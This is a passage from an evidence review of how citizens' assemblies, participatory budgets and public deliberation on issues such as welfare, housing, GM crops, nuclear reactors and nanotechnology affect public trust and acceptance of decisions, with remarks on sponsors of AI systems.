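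Averaged over the other conditions, a referendum raised perceived fairness by 1.5 points and acceptance by 1.2, while a mini-public whose advice was followed raised them by 1.0 and 0.6. Letting everyone vote seems to reassure people on the losing side more than letting a few people deliberate, which fits the village experiments in Indonesia and Afghanistan. Germann and colleagues had expected people to mind less when voters overturned a mini-public's recommendation than when politicians did. The averages differ in that direction, but the difference is well within what chance would produce.

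### Backfire or merely a lost gain

The two experiments agree that following the advice helps. They disagree about whether ignoring it does harm, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The Belgian scale runs from 1 to 7, a range of six points, and the Irish scale has a range of ten. On the Irish scale the Belgian loss in fairness would be about

0.64 × 10/6 ≈ 1.1 points.

The Irish estimate for a mini-public that parliament overruled is a gain of 0.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.8, so a loss of 1.1 is far outside it.

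The scenarios differed in ways that may explain the gap. In the Belgian articles, the Flemish government set up the mini-public itself and then went against it, which looks insincere. The Irish text presented a mini-public as one possible stage before parliament or the voters decided, so overruling it was less of a broken promise. Irish respondents may also have expected less because their governments have acted on some assemblies' proposals but not on others.

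Another possible explanation for the milder Irish reaction is that the losers took some comfort from learning that a group of well-informed citizens had agreed with them. In Belgium, the computer chose the measures at random, so the mini-public often recommended things the respondent did not want. Losing by itself can't explain the milder Irish reaction, because an exploratory analysis of the Belgian data suggests that ignoring the mini-public reduced acceptance most among people who disliked the measures the government chose.

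Whichever explanation is right, a company that commissions a public exercise on its own AI system is more like the Belgian government than the Irish parliament, because it asks the question, receives the answer and decides whether to act on it.

These findings put sponsors in an awkward position, because people want mini-publics to be advisory but judge a government more harshly for rejecting their advice. These attitudes are compatible, since people can want a government to be free to reject advice and still expect a reason when it does. Neither experiment tested whether a good explanation would soften the reaction, and Van Dijk and Lefevere leave this question to later research. Earlier Swedish work suggests that it might, as it found that politicians gained acceptance by listening and explaining. Snohomish County promised its assembly only a response, so if it rejects the assembly's advice,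 it will be relying on its explanation to soften the reaction.

### The people who changed their minds

In Ireland, the mini-public had an effect only among people who scored their trust in politicians at 5 or below on a scale from 0 to 10. Among people with more trust, holding a mini-public changed neither perceived fairness nor acceptance, even when parliament followed its advice.

This is stronger evidence than that for similar claims about Germany's constituency days and the Dutch participatory budgets. Those studies followed distrustful people over time, so regression to the mean could explain some of the improvement. Germann and colleagues compared distrustful people who read about a mini-public with equally distrustful people who did not, so regression to the mean would affect both groups alike. Dividing the samples makes them smaller, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

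The result can be reconciled with the German conjoint experiment, in which people with low external efficacy rated mini-publics slightly below average. Someone who distrusts politicians may be lukewarm about mini-publics and still prefer a decision that involved one to a decision politicians made alone.

### Process and outcome

In *Process vs. Outcome?*, Werner and Marien (2020) mainly argue that researchers should compare participation with the way governments ordinarily decide. Many researchers instead ask whether participation narrows the gap between winners and losers, reasoning that people who care about fairness should rate a fair process the same whether or not they got their way. Werner and Marien think this standard is unrealistic.

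The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion. In an invented example, winners rate the fairness of a decision by elected politicians 7 out of 10, and losers rate it 4. When citizens take part, the ratings rise to 8 and 5. The gap between winners and losers is still three points, so by the usual standard participation has had no effect. But losers rate the process one point fairer than when politicians decide alone.

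Werner and Marien analysed twelve experiments in the Netherlands and Sweden, with 5,352 people in total. In all twelve, people judged a participatory process fairer than one run by elected representatives, even when they disliked the outcome. The cases could be divisive. In the first experiment, for example, participants watched a film about a hypothetical plan to house 150 Syrian refugees in their municipality, according to the appendix to *Process vs. Outcome?*.

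Twelve results in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance. They are consistent with the earlier Swedish finding that the outcome matters more than the procedure, because the procedure can still have a smaller effect. They also concern fairness, which is easier to shift than acceptance. Van Dijk and Lefevere found the same difference in Belgium, where following the mini-public's advice made the process seem fairer to people regardless of their views on the measures, but did not detectably increase acceptance among those who disliked the measures most.

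Where people have a low opinion of ordinary politics, a mini-public can easily look better by comparison, and the Irish result suggests that this explains most of the improvement. A sponsor that the public already trusts, such as a Swiss university developing AI, might therefore gain much less from a mini-public than a distrusted sponsor would.

### Who sits in the room

All these scenarios described mini-publics much as their advocates do, as a fair sample of the population, but real ones are rarely so representative. Germann's *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* reports a later Irish experiment with 1,308 people, which kept the proposal for a basic income but varied who the members were. Parliament always followed the mini-public's advice, and the decision again always went against the respondent's own view.

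Some respondents read that the mini-public's members closely matched the population. Others read that it had too many university graduates, or too many people who had initially disagreed with the respondent on the question. The surplus was 5 or 20 percentage points. The table shows the effect of each mini-public compared with parliament deciding alone. A gain of 0.17 is about 60% of a standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

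| Membership | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the population | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| 5 points too many graduates | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| 20 points too many graduates | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| 5 points too many opponents | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| 20 points too many opponents | −0.01 | −0.01 |

A small bias in the mini-public removed at least half the gain, and a large surplus of opponents removed all of it. Even the large surplus did not push the scores significantly below those for parliament alone.

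An honest lottery will often produce a bias of five points. If half the population supports a policy, the share of supporters in a random group of *n* people has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*),

which is 5 percentage points for a group of 100 and about 9 for a group of 29. A group the size of Snohomish County's assembly would therefore miss the true figure by more than five points more often than not, even without self-selection. Organisers seldom set quotas for opinions, and it was a surplus of opponents that did the most damage.

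Respondents may have reacted partly to being told about a bias at all. Telling people that a group has five percentage points too many graduates suggests that something went wrong, but few newspapers would report it. Germann points out that the large Irish citizens' assembly of 2016 to 2018 had too many middle-class and highly educated members and that the Irish media hardly discussed this. But opponents of a future assembly's conclusions would have good reason to bring up such a bias.

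Evidence from a real assembly is less alarming, because none of six facts about its members significantly changed people's average willingness to accept recommendations from such an assembly. Luxembourg's government held the assembly, on climate, in 2022. Halfway through it, researchers surveyed 2,250 residents and showed each of them either one true fact about the 60 members and their substitutes or no fact. One group learned that 80% of the members were satisfied with the government, compared with 60% of the population. Another learned that Luxembourg nationals made up 53% of both the members and the population. Average willingness was 6.2 out of 10 among those who received no fact.

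The researchers did find effects when they divided the sample by what people had thought of such assemblies a few months earlier. Sceptics who learned that the share of nationals was right were 0.5 points more willing to accept the recommendations than sceptics who received no fact. For three of the five facts about an imbalance, enthusiasts who read the fact were less willing than those who received none. These results are plausible but shaky, because six facts and two groups made twelve comparisons, and all those within a group used the same people as the baseline. If the enthusiasts who received no fact happened to give high scores, every fact would seem to have made the others less willing.

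A 20-point bias in membership mattered a lot in Ireland and little in Luxembourg. The Irish respondents had just lost, and the overrepresented members were people who disagreed with them, so they could blame the loss on the bias. In Luxembourg the assembly had not yet recommended anything. People may take little interest in who sits on a mini-public until it reaches a conclusion they dislike.

The experiments also cast doubt on the simplest version of "people like me", in which everyone wants more members of their own kind. Irish graduates disliked a surplus of graduates as much as non-graduates did. In Luxembourg, learning that the assembly had too few people with little schooling lowered acceptance by almost a point among better-educated respondents and had no clear effect on the less educated. In the Northern Ireland survey, unionists, who want to stay in the UK, rated the importance of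 including nationalists, who want to leave it, at 7.8 out of 10. Respondents gave only 4.3 for including politicians. People seem to care more that the members are ordinary people from all sides than that the members resemble them.

### Outside the survey

The main weakness of these experiments is that all the respondents read about the mini-public, unlike the residents of a real city. Suppose that following a mini-public's advice raises trust in the government's transport policy by 0.20 points among people who read about it, as in Belgium, and that one resident in ten does. The average across the city then rises by

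0.20 × 0.1 = 0.02 points

on a seven-point scale, which no ordinary opinion poll could detect. The loss from ignoring the advice shrinks in the same way, unless a broken promise gets more coverage than a kept one.

In the first Irish experiment, 22% of respondents could not correctly say a few questions later whether the decision had involved a mini-public, and 40% were wrong about what the final decision was. The results were similar among the people who remembered everything, so inattention doesn't undermine the comparison. But the errors suggest that people would remember little of a newspaper report about such a decision.

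Most of the decisions were also hypothetical. Nobody in Ireland was about to lose their welfare benefits, and someone who rates an unwelcome hypothetical decision 6 out of 10 for acceptance may behave differently when a real one raises their taxes. Respondents read a neutral account, with no party leader telling them that the members were activists or that the process was a waste of money. They answered within minutes, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts even a week, or what happens when a government ignores one mini-public after another. Germann and colleagues think repeated rejection could produce the backlash they did not find after a single rejection.

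The samples are a smaller problem. The Belgian panel had too many men, older people and people interested in politics, and the first Irish sample had too few people with little education or little interest in politics. Both samples may have been more attentive than the general public. But random assignment makes the comparison within each sample sound, and studies in several countries have found similar results for advice that governments follow.

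The findings are harder to apply to a technology. The Belgian and Irish experiments were about transport and welfare, not whether a machine works. A person could think it fair that a citizens' panel wrote the rules for a hospital's diagnostic software, accept the rules, and still want a doctor to check the diagnosis. To find out whether public input changes that, researchers would have to describe the same AI system to everyone, vary only who shaped its rules, and ask how much people would rely on it.

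## What the wider public noticed after real exercises

If 100 people take part in an assembly in a country of 5 million adults, and each gains 20 points of trust in government on a scale from 0 to 100, the national average rises by

100 × 20 / 5,000,000 = 0.0004 points.

Any larger change has to come from nonparticipants, many of whom never hear of the exercise. The change in the average is then roughly

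*a × e*,

where *a* is the share of the public who know about the exercise and *e* is its average effect on those people.

In a hypothetical example, a government adopts an assembly's recommendations. A fifth of adults hear about this and their trust rises by 4 points on average, so the national average rises by 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points. If the government instead ignores the recommendations and the members complain to the newspapers, two-fifths of adults hear about the quarrel and their trust falls by 5 points on average, so the national average falls by 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. Publicity magnifies the effect of whatever the government does, so it is risky for a government that hasn't yet decided whether to act on the advice.

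Changes of this size are also hard to detect. If trust scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would have to survey nearly 10,000 people before the exercise and another 10,000 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise of 0.8. Detecting the fall of 2 points would take about 1,600 people each time. Fewer would be enough if the same people answered both surveys. And *e* may be close to zero even when an exercise goes well. In a survey experiment in five European countries, Saude (2025) found that reading about a climate assembly made little difference to most people.

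The formula leaves out people who benefit without knowing why. A city that often consults its residents may make better decisions, and someone who has never heard of any of its panels could still notice the improvement. A 2011 survey of 9,022 people in 30 Finnish municipalities provides a hint of this. People thought decision-making was fairer where the municipality gave residents opportunities to discuss policy, though they were no more satisfied with the results. But well-run municipalities may be more inclined to hold discussions, and 30 municipalities is a small sample.

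### Four Dutch cases

Jelle Turkenburg, a researcher in public administration, looked for effects on the wider public in four real cases. Three were participatory budgets, in Amsterdam-East, Amsterdam-South and Enschede-South, and one was a citizens' assembly in the province of Drenthe. All were hybrids, in which a small group holds discussions and a much larger one votes or sends in its views. For the budgets, Turkenburg surveyed a panel of residents before and after, as described in *Assessing the impact of Dutch participatory budgeting processes on the political attitudes*. The surveys measured residents' political trust and external efficacy, and were used to test whether any change depended on how fair they thought the process was or how much influence they felt they had over it.

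The University of Twente, which awarded Turkenburg a doctorate for this work in May 2026, reports that around three-quarters of those surveyed were broadly aware of the process in their area. Most of them knew about the vote but were largely unaware of the discussions that came before it or of the results. In most cases, greater awareness did not lead to greater political trust.

People who knew about the processes tended to be more engaged in politics already, or to trust it more. In a single survey, that difference could look like an effect of the process, but Turkenburg had surveys from before and after.

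The difference also makes it less likely that real exercises will win back disaffected people. The Irish survey experiment found benefits among people with little trust in politicians, but the researchers had shown them the description. In the Dutch cases, the people whose trust had the most room to rise were the least likely to find out that an exercise had taken place.

### What people in Drenthe knew

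Drenthe is a rural province with about half a million inhabitants. The organisers of its assembly on housing sent 30,000 letters, recruited in the streets of two towns and left leaflets in every village hall. About 6,500 residents filled in a questionnaire on housing, and 2,359 entered the lottery for places. Over four meetings between March and June 2024, the members adopted 26 recommendations, each by a two-thirds majority. In September the provincial parliament told the executive to turn them into policy proposals unless compelling interests prevented it.

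Two months later, 54% of the 1,541 residents who answered a survey had not seen, read or heard anything about the assembly. Jasperse, de Zeeuw and Teule (2025), in *Evaluation report*, an assessment for the province, put the share who knew "quite a lot" at 4%. Of the 46% who had heard of it, about four in five did not know what it had recommended. So the share of all respondents who knew the recommendations was about

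0.46 × 0.20 ≈ 0.09,

or one in eleven. Even that is probably too high for the province as a whole. The respondents belonged to a standing panel of residents who answer the provincial parliament's surveys, and the organisers had used the same panel to recruit for the assembly.

Awareness was well below the average of three-quarters that Turkenburg found, probably because only the budgets ended in a public vote. In an assembly, most residents have nothing to do after they fill in the questionnaire.

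Compared with a survey of 2,651 panel members in January, before the assembly met, there was no clear rise in trust in the province or in the feeling that it listens. (The researchers had removed anyone who took part in the assembly.) How much this null result means depends on how large an effect anyone should have expected. In the Belgian survey experiment, a government that followed a mini-public's advice gained 0.20 points of trust on transport policy on a seven-point scale, or about 0.13 on the five-point scale in Drenthe. If everyone who had heard of the assembly had reacted like that, the average would have risen by

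0.46 × 0.13 ≈ 0.06 points.

If the standard deviation was 0.8, surveys of this size would have had about a two-in-three chance of detecting such a rise. The result therefore makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

The second survey took place in November, before respondents could have credited the province with carrying out any of the recommendations. On 18 December 2024, the province adopted a housing plan that incorporated the assembly's housing recommendations, with an annex explaining what it would do about all 26 recommendations. A later survey might have found more trust, if people had heard about the plan.

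Jasperse and colleagues found that the more people knew about how the assembly worked, the more their trust and their feeling of being heard had grown. They infer that better publicity could raise trust across the province. That may be right, but the people who knew more were also better educated, richer, older and more interested in politics. They may have had other reasons to trust the province more in 2024, and people whose trust was growing may have been more inclined to read its newsletters. Publicity would have to change the minds of people who don't currently pay attention, and the survey offers little evidence about them.

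Participants' trust in the province did not rise significantly. Among those who attended both the first and the last meeting, the average went from 3.04 to 3.09 on a four-point scale. They did become more satisfied with provincial democracy, and the share who trusted that the province governed in good cooperation with residents rose from 62% to 74%. But in interviews they were cautious about whether the province would act on their advice, and said that their trust depended on it. Only about half expected it to adopt the advice in full. Residents who had not taken part would probably not trust the province any sooner than those who had helped to write the recommendations.

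### A say over a patch of grass

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Turkenburg, 2025), an analysis of 23 interviews with residents about a participatory budget in Amsterdam, suggests why people can know about a process and remain unmoved. Some people's support for politics grew because they felt heard or could see that the vote had directly affected policy. Whether it grew also depended on how much they cared about the issue, whether the budget was large enough to matter, and whether the city explained the process. People also interpreted the process in light of the different views of government they brought to it.

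The University of Twente reports that some interviewees called the process "pseudocracy", and one described it as a say over "a patch of grass". They thought the city had kept a promise about something trivial while deciding everything important elsewhere. This is a problem for the usual advice to start with small, safe topics where the sponsor can guarantee it will act on the public's input, because doing so may persuade people only that the sponsor keeps the major decisions to itself.

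In a summary of the project, *Hybrid Democratic Innovations* (2025), Turkenburg concludes that adding a public vote to a small discussion has only a limited effect on the general public's support for politics. The obstacles include one-off processes, poor feedback on what happened to people's input, and failure to act on it. Turkenburg thinks these combined processes could do more if they gave the public real influence over policy and reported back properly. None of the four cases met all these conditions, so this remains a reasonable hypothesis.

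### Interested people who stopped following

Results might be better among people who wanted to take part but missed out. In 2017 the Brussels regional parliament wrote to 8,000 randomly chosen residents about a citizens' panel on transport. Of the 377 who volunteered, 40 got a place. Researchers surveyed the other volunteers in June 2018, about seven months after the panel finished, and 209 replied.

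All of these respondents had offered to give up several days for the panel. Even so, 51% said they had not followed its work, and 62% had not read its final report. Yet 61% had a positive view of the results, so some of them must have approved of the results without reading the report.

They thought less well of the members. Almost half (48%) thought the members had put their own interests before the common good, and 42% thought they had come to defend their opinions without listening to anyone else. Most of these respondents had not watched the discussions and were guessing. Participants in such panels usually describe the discussions as respectful, as they did in Drenthe, but evidently people outside don't automatically hear about this. The volunteers may also have been a little resentful about losing the draw. Of those who answered, 88% had been through higher education, so they are a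 poor guide to what the rest of Brussels thought.

The Brussels figures suggest that *a* in the formula is too simple. Fewer people follow what a panel does than know it exists, and fewer still know what became of its advice. If trust depends on uptake, people need to know what became of the advice.

### Where more people were paying attention

Conditions were better in Welver, a small municipality in western Germany where people had argued for years about what to do with a run-down sports and events hall. In December 2024 and January 2025, 30 randomly chosen residents met three times and advised the council. The research institute GESIS surveyed the population online before and after. The results appear in *A citizens' assembly can build trust* (2025), an interview with Andreas Meinlschmidt, who was responsible for the exercise at the organisation that ran it.

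Awareness was unusually high, and most respondents regarded the group as trustworthy. They trusted it more than they trusted the local council. Afterwards, fewer people agreed that political compromise is a betrayal of principles, an unusual effect in a wider population. But political efficacy and willingness to take part in politics hardly changed.

The interview's title overstates these results. People trusted 30 of their neighbours more than their councillors, but this compares two bodies at one time and doesn't show that trust in the council, which sponsored the exercise, rose. Trust in a sponsor could even fall if residents conclude that ordinary people do the job better. The interview also doesn't mention a comparison municipality, so a change in the national mood in the months before a German general election could account for some of the shift on compromise. It helped that the council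 accepted the recommendations at a public meeting, but this was an easier step than repairing a hall would be.

The US state of Oregon uses the post to tell the wider public about its citizen panels. Oregonians often vote directly on proposed laws. Under the state's Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of about two dozen randomly chosen voters spends several days studying one proposal, then writes a page with its main findings and the arguments on each side. The state prints this page in the official pamphlet it mails to voters. Katherine Knobloch and colleagues surveyed Oregon voters and linked knowing about the review, or using the panel's page, to gains in political efficacy.

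This is among the more encouraging findings on nonparticipants. A plausible reason is that the statement reaches people just when they have to make a decision and helps them make it. Residents of Drenthe had no such use for 26 recommendations on housing. However, people who read official pamphlets are probably more confident about politics anyway. Efficacy also differs from trust, since a voter may feel better able to judge a proposed law and still have a low opinion of the legislature.

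There is little research overall. Van der Does and Jacquet found only 60 studies from 1999 to 2018, and they attribute the uncertainty to this shortage of evidence rather than to repeated failures. They did find some consistent signs that mini-publics can affect nonparticipants. The newer Dutch studies suggest that these effects don't often include a change in political trust.

### Ireland's assemblies and referendums

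Ireland has put the work of mini-publics before the public more often than any other country. Any change to its constitution requires a referendum, so when an assembly recommends an amendment and the government takes it up, every voter gets to decide. According to an article from Tilburg University, this combination of assembly and referendum led to breakthroughs on gay marriage and abortion. Advocates elsewhere often cite it as a model, but the full record is more mixed.

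| Referendum | What the mini-public had advised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage, May 2015 | Allow it | 62% yes |
| Minimum age for presidents, May 2015 | Lower it from 35 | 73% no |
| Abortion, May 2018 | Let parliament legislate for it | 66% yes |
| Blasphemy, October 2018 | Remove the existing offence | 65% yes |
| Definition of the family, March 2024 | Protect families not based on marriage | 68% no |
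| Care, March 2024 | Replace the clause on women in the home | 74% no |

The advice on marriage, the president's age and blasphemy came from the Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014, in which 66 randomly chosen citizens sat with 33 politicians and a chair. For abortion, the government set up a new assembly of 99 citizens chaired by a judge. A clause in the constitution then gave a foetus the same right to life as the pregnant woman, which amounted to a near-total ban. In April 2017, after five weekends of evidence and discussion, 87% of the members voted against keeping the clause unchanged, and 64% favoured allowing abortion without requiring a reason, at least early in pregnancy.

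The assembly's recommendations were more liberal than many politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee then considered the same questions and backed repeal, with abortion available on request up to 12 weeks. In 2018, voters replaced the old clause with one allowing parliament to regulate abortion by law, which was close to what the assembly had asked for.

The two defeats in March 2024 followed a 2021 report by another assembly of 99 citizens, this one on gender equality. The assembly recommended three changes to the constitution. One was an explicit guarantee of gender equality and non-discrimination, which the government did not put to voters. The government reworded the other two.

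The constitution protects the family founded on marriage. The assembly wanted it to protect private and family life, without limiting that protection to married families. The government proposed to recognise families founded on marriage or on "other durable relationships", and opponents asked what "durable" meant and who would decide.

The constitution also says that a woman supports the common good by her life within the home. The assembly wanted to replace this with a gender-neutral clause obliging the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. The government's text mentioned only the care that family members give one another, and said that the state would "strive to support" it. Some disability campaigners objected that the new clause left care to families and committed the state to very little. A voter who fully agreed with the assembly's report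 could therefore have had good reason to vote no.

Most of the main parties had backed both amendments. The result shows that this support, together with an assembly's, isn't enough to pass an amendment that voters dislike or don't understand. It isn't evidence that voters distrusted the assembly, because people might have voted no in 2024 for other reasons. They might have disagreed with the assembly's aims, disliked the wording, been irritated with the government or been confused about what would change. Turnout was only 44%, compared with 64% in the abortion referendum, so the result is also weak evidence of what the majority who stayed at home thought.

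Referendum victories are no easier to interpret than defeats. Two-thirds of Irish voters put the abortion ban into the constitution in 1983, and the same share voted to remove it in 2018. Opinion had been changing for decades, and nobody can say what the 2018 result would have been without a citizens' assembly. The assembly's main effect may have been to persuade politicians that it was safe to hold the vote.

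The votes of May 2015 come closest to a controlled comparison. On the same day, 62% of voters approved one of the Convention's proposals and 73% rejected another. Trust in the Convention cannot explain the difference, since both proposals came from it. Voters seem to have judged each proposal mostly on what it would do.

To measure how the 2024 defeats affected trust, researchers would have needed to survey the same voters before and after, and ask whether they knew that an assembly had been involved. The nearest evidence is a survey experiment by Germann and colleagues, in which people on the losing side of an imaginary Irish referendum thought it at least as fair when voters had overturned a mini-public's advice as when there had been no mini-public. This suggests that people who voted yes in 2024 did not necessarily think the vote unfair, though they may still have blamed the government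 for the wording.

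## Case evidence from genetically modified crops, nuclear power, nanotechnology and wind farms

Ireland's assemblies dealt with marriage, abortion and family law, so they can't show whether taking part makes people trust a technology. A few exercises on technologies are documented well enough to provide some evidence. Britain debated genetically modified (GM) crops in 2003, US researchers held a forum on nanotechnology in 2008, and South Korea let 471 citizens decide in 2017 whether to finish two part-built nuclear reactors. For wind farms, much of the evidence comes from surveys of people living near turbines, and none of the four cases had a proper control group.

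### Britain's debate on GM crops

By 2002 British shops had taken a GM tomato paste off their shelves and campaigners had attacked fields where GM crops were being tested. Ministers also remembered "mad cow" disease, when the government had told people that beef was safe and then had to retract the claim. An advisory commission recommended a public debate before the government decided whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. The government agreed. According to Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006), in *On evaluating the GM Nation?*, it also pledged to take the views of ordinary people into account as well as those of its experts.

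The debate, known as GM Nation, ran for six weeks in June and July 2003. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005), written by its official evaluators, describes three parts. About 20,000 people went to more than 600 open meetings, which ranged from six professionally run national events to meetings organised by local voluntary groups. Anyone could fill in a questionnaire on paper or online, and the organisers received 36,553. The organisers also recruited 77 people who were not already involved in the issue and divided them into ten small groups, each of which met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, the members looked into GM crops for themselves and kept diaries. They filled in the questionnaire at the start of each meeting.

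In the questionnaires, 54% of respondents never wanted GM crops grown in Britain and 2% would accept them in any circumstances, according to *Most Britons oppose GM crops* (2003) by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM food. But people had chosen to respond, and those with strong opinions were the most likely to do so. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that when the pollster MORI surveyed the public immediately afterwards, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither.

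The two sets of figures come from different questions, so the gap between 54% and 36% doesn't measure the bias. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, made a fairer comparison by putting equivalent questions to a representative sample of 1,363 people. They found both outright opposition and a good deal of ambivalence, and concluded that the open responses were not fully representative. The journalist Michael McCarthy reported that the biotechnology industry's trade body went further, claiming that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms. The debate's chairman rejected that claim.

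The 77 recruits are better evidence of what engagement does, because the organisers chose them and most had no fixed position at the start. The Open University's *The GM Nation? debate* describes how their views hardened over the two weeks. They became more convinced that GM technology could bring medical benefits, but also more worried about its risks and very unsure about its long-term effects on health. They wanted to delay GM crops, whereas just over half the people in the open debate wanted to rule them out for good.

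The debate's official report concluded that people's attitudes hardened and their concerns grew as they engaged more with the subject, according to Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003). The evidence is thin. Among 77 people, a change of ten percentage points is about eight people. The organisers called the groups a control on the open meetings, but testing the effect of engagement would have required another group that answered the questionnaire twice without meeting or studying the subject. Newspapers were full of GM stories that summer, so some recruits might have grown more worried even if they had stayed at home.

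Still, the direction of this result is some evidence against the idea that participation reassures people. The result is also hard to describe as a simple loss of trust, since belief in the benefits rose along with concern about the risks.

### A fair hearing from a government nobody expected to listen

The evaluators also asked people at the six national meetings about the process and the sponsor. *Analysis of a normative framework for evaluating public engagement exercises* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2008) reports answers from 620 of the roughly 1,000 people who attended.

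| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The way the event was run allowed me to have my say | 78% | 15% |
| The people running it were not promoting a specific view | 61% | 18% |
| There is no hidden agenda behind the event | 23% | 56% |
| The government will take the feedback seriously | 16% | 72% |
| The event came too late to influence policy | 80% | 11% |

Most people thought well of the way the meetings were run and badly of the government that had commissioned them. The two opinions were also nearly unrelated. The evaluators used principal components analysis, which sorts questions into clusters whose answers tend to rise and fall together, and found two clusters. One contained the questions about influence, timing and hidden agendas. The other contained those about having a say, having enough time and understanding the task. Each question has a "loading" on each cluster,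 a number that shows how closely it belongs. Multiplying the loadings of two questions and adding the results gives their approximate correlation. For expecting the government to listen and being able to have one's say, it is

(0.832 × 0.067) + (0.045 × 0.757) ≈ 0.09,

where 1 would mean that the answers always went together and 0 that they had nothing to do with each other. In the laboratory, people who have a say tend to think better of the procedure. At these meetings, that goodwill seems to have stopped short of the sponsor.

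The people who came to the debate were far from typical, as 66% had a degree, compared with about 20% of the population. But the wider public was no more trusting. Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust* cites a national survey from about a year after the debate, in which 81% supported public consultation on science but some 70% thought the government did not listen to the results. Opinion of the technology also worsened. In 2002, people who thought the risks of GM food outweighed the benefits outnumbered those who thought the opposite by 23 percentage points, and by 2004 the gap was 42 points. The debate probably explains little of that change, because most of the public took no part in it.

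In March 2004 the government approved one GM maize in principle and refused a GM beet and a GM oilseed rape. In its farm trials, the beet and rape had been worse for wildlife than conventional crops, and the maize had been better. The company that owned the maize withdrew it within weeks, complaining about the conditions attached to the approval.

Researchers disagree about whether the government-sponsored debate had any influence. Taylor-Gooby thinks the views expressed in it helped turn the government away from the course it had seemed to prefer. Rowe and colleagues call its influence minor and see no clear sign of it in the policy that followed. They have the better case on the decision itself, because general unease about GM crops can't explain why ministers approved one crop and refused two others. Public hostility helped keep GM food out of the shops, but it had started doing so years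 before the debate. The 72% who doubted that the government would take their feedback seriously had therefore judged it fairly well.

### Two reactors in South Korea

South Korea's government gave its citizens much more power. Moon Jae-in, who became president in 2017, had said he would cancel two reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. By then, according to Nuclear Engineering International, work was 29.5% complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion). Moon handed the question to a public deliberation committee and, as Aju Daily reported, promised to respect its recommendation. The operator paused construction for three months, at an expected cost of about 100 billion won ($88 million), according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

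The committee ran a deliberative poll. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) explains that the committee interviewed about 20,000 people by phone and then selected 500 to reflect the country's population. Of these, 478 came to the orientation and 471 stayed to the end, an unusually low dropout rate. Participants received a 70-page briefing book. According to Participedia, the committee wrote the chapters on the procedure and on nuclear power, and each side wrote a chapter making its own case. Participants also heard lectures from competing experts, questioned them, and talked in small groups, ending with a three-day meeting in October.

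The committee surveyed opinion four times. In the first survey, 36.6% wanted to resume construction, 27.6% wanted to stop it and 35.8% were undecided. In the last, when participants had to choose, 59.5% voted to resume and 40.5% to stop. If nobody switched sides, nearly two-thirds of the undecided chose to resume. With 471 participants, the margin of error is between four and five points either way, so the majority was too large to be explained by sampling chance.

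It would be easy to read this as a gain in trust in nuclear power. But the committee also asked about the country's longer-term policy, and the answers, reported by Power Magazine, point the other way. Just over half (53.2%) wanted South Korea to reduce its reliance on nuclear power, 35.5% wanted to maintain it and only 9.7% wanted to expand it. The same people answered both questions, so the two majorities must overlap by at least

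59.5 + 53.2 − 100 = 12.7 percentage points.

At least one participant in eight therefore wanted to finish the reactors and also to have less nuclear power. A vote for a particular plant is a poor measure of trust in nuclear power, since someone can dislike the technology and still think it wasteful to abandon $1.4 billion of construction.

The results on decision acceptance were better for the sponsor. More than nine in ten participants told the committee that they would respect the result even if it went against their own view. Even if a full 10% would not have, and all of them were among the 40.5% on the losing side, about three-quarters of the losers would still have been willing to respect the result. That is a high figure, given that the Swedish experiments found that acceptance depends heavily on getting one's way. However, participants answered before the committee announced the result,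 when respecting it required nothing of them.

Moon kept the promise and work resumed, although the result went against the president's own policy. A sponsor that acts on advice it didn't want gives people a good reason to trust it next time. It's unclear whether other Koreans drew that conclusion, because the last three surveys covered only the participants. A Korean reporter who had long been active on energy issues had mixed feelings, arguing in The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question* that Moon was also trying to end a controversy and that a democratic procedure doesn't guarantee a good decision.

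The format doesn't seem to push people towards nuclear power. Matsui (2020) compares Shin-Gori with a deliberative poll that Japan's government held in 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident. Support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly in the Japanese poll. Its participants were discussing the country's energy supply in 2030, while the Koreans were discussing two plants already under construction. Most of the Koreans also wanted less nuclear power in the longer term.

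### The American forum on nanotechnology

GM crops and nuclear reactors were already controversial when the public had a say. Many scholars recommend asking people much earlier, before companies and campaigners have taken sides. The National Citizens' Technology Forum tried this in March 2008, when hardly any of the products it discussed existed. Its subject was the use of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre) and related fields to enhance human abilities, for instance with brain implants or bionic eyes.

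*National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) describes how six universities across the United States recruited 74 people through advertisements and paid them $500 each. Participants read a 61-page background document, met in their local groups for a weekend, joined nine two-hour online sessions with experts and the other groups, and met again for a weekend to write recommendations.

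The share of participants who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks fell from 82% before the forum to 66% afterwards. The share who felt worried rose from 65% to 80%. Support for public funding of the research fell from 7.3 to 6.3 on an 11-point scale, but 98% called themselves hopeful both before and after.

*Creating informed public opinion* (Cobb, 2011) reports that, on another question, the share who thought the benefits greater than the risks rose from 23% to 46%. This seems to contradict the result above because the question let people say they had no opinion, and more than half did so at the start. The last two columns of the table leave out people with no opinion.

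| Opinion | Before | After | Before, among those with an opinion | After, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits greater | 23% | 46% | 51% | 47% |
| About equal | 16% | 23% | 36% | 24% |
| Risks greater | 6% | 28% | 13% | 29% |
| No opinion | 55% | 3% | – | – |

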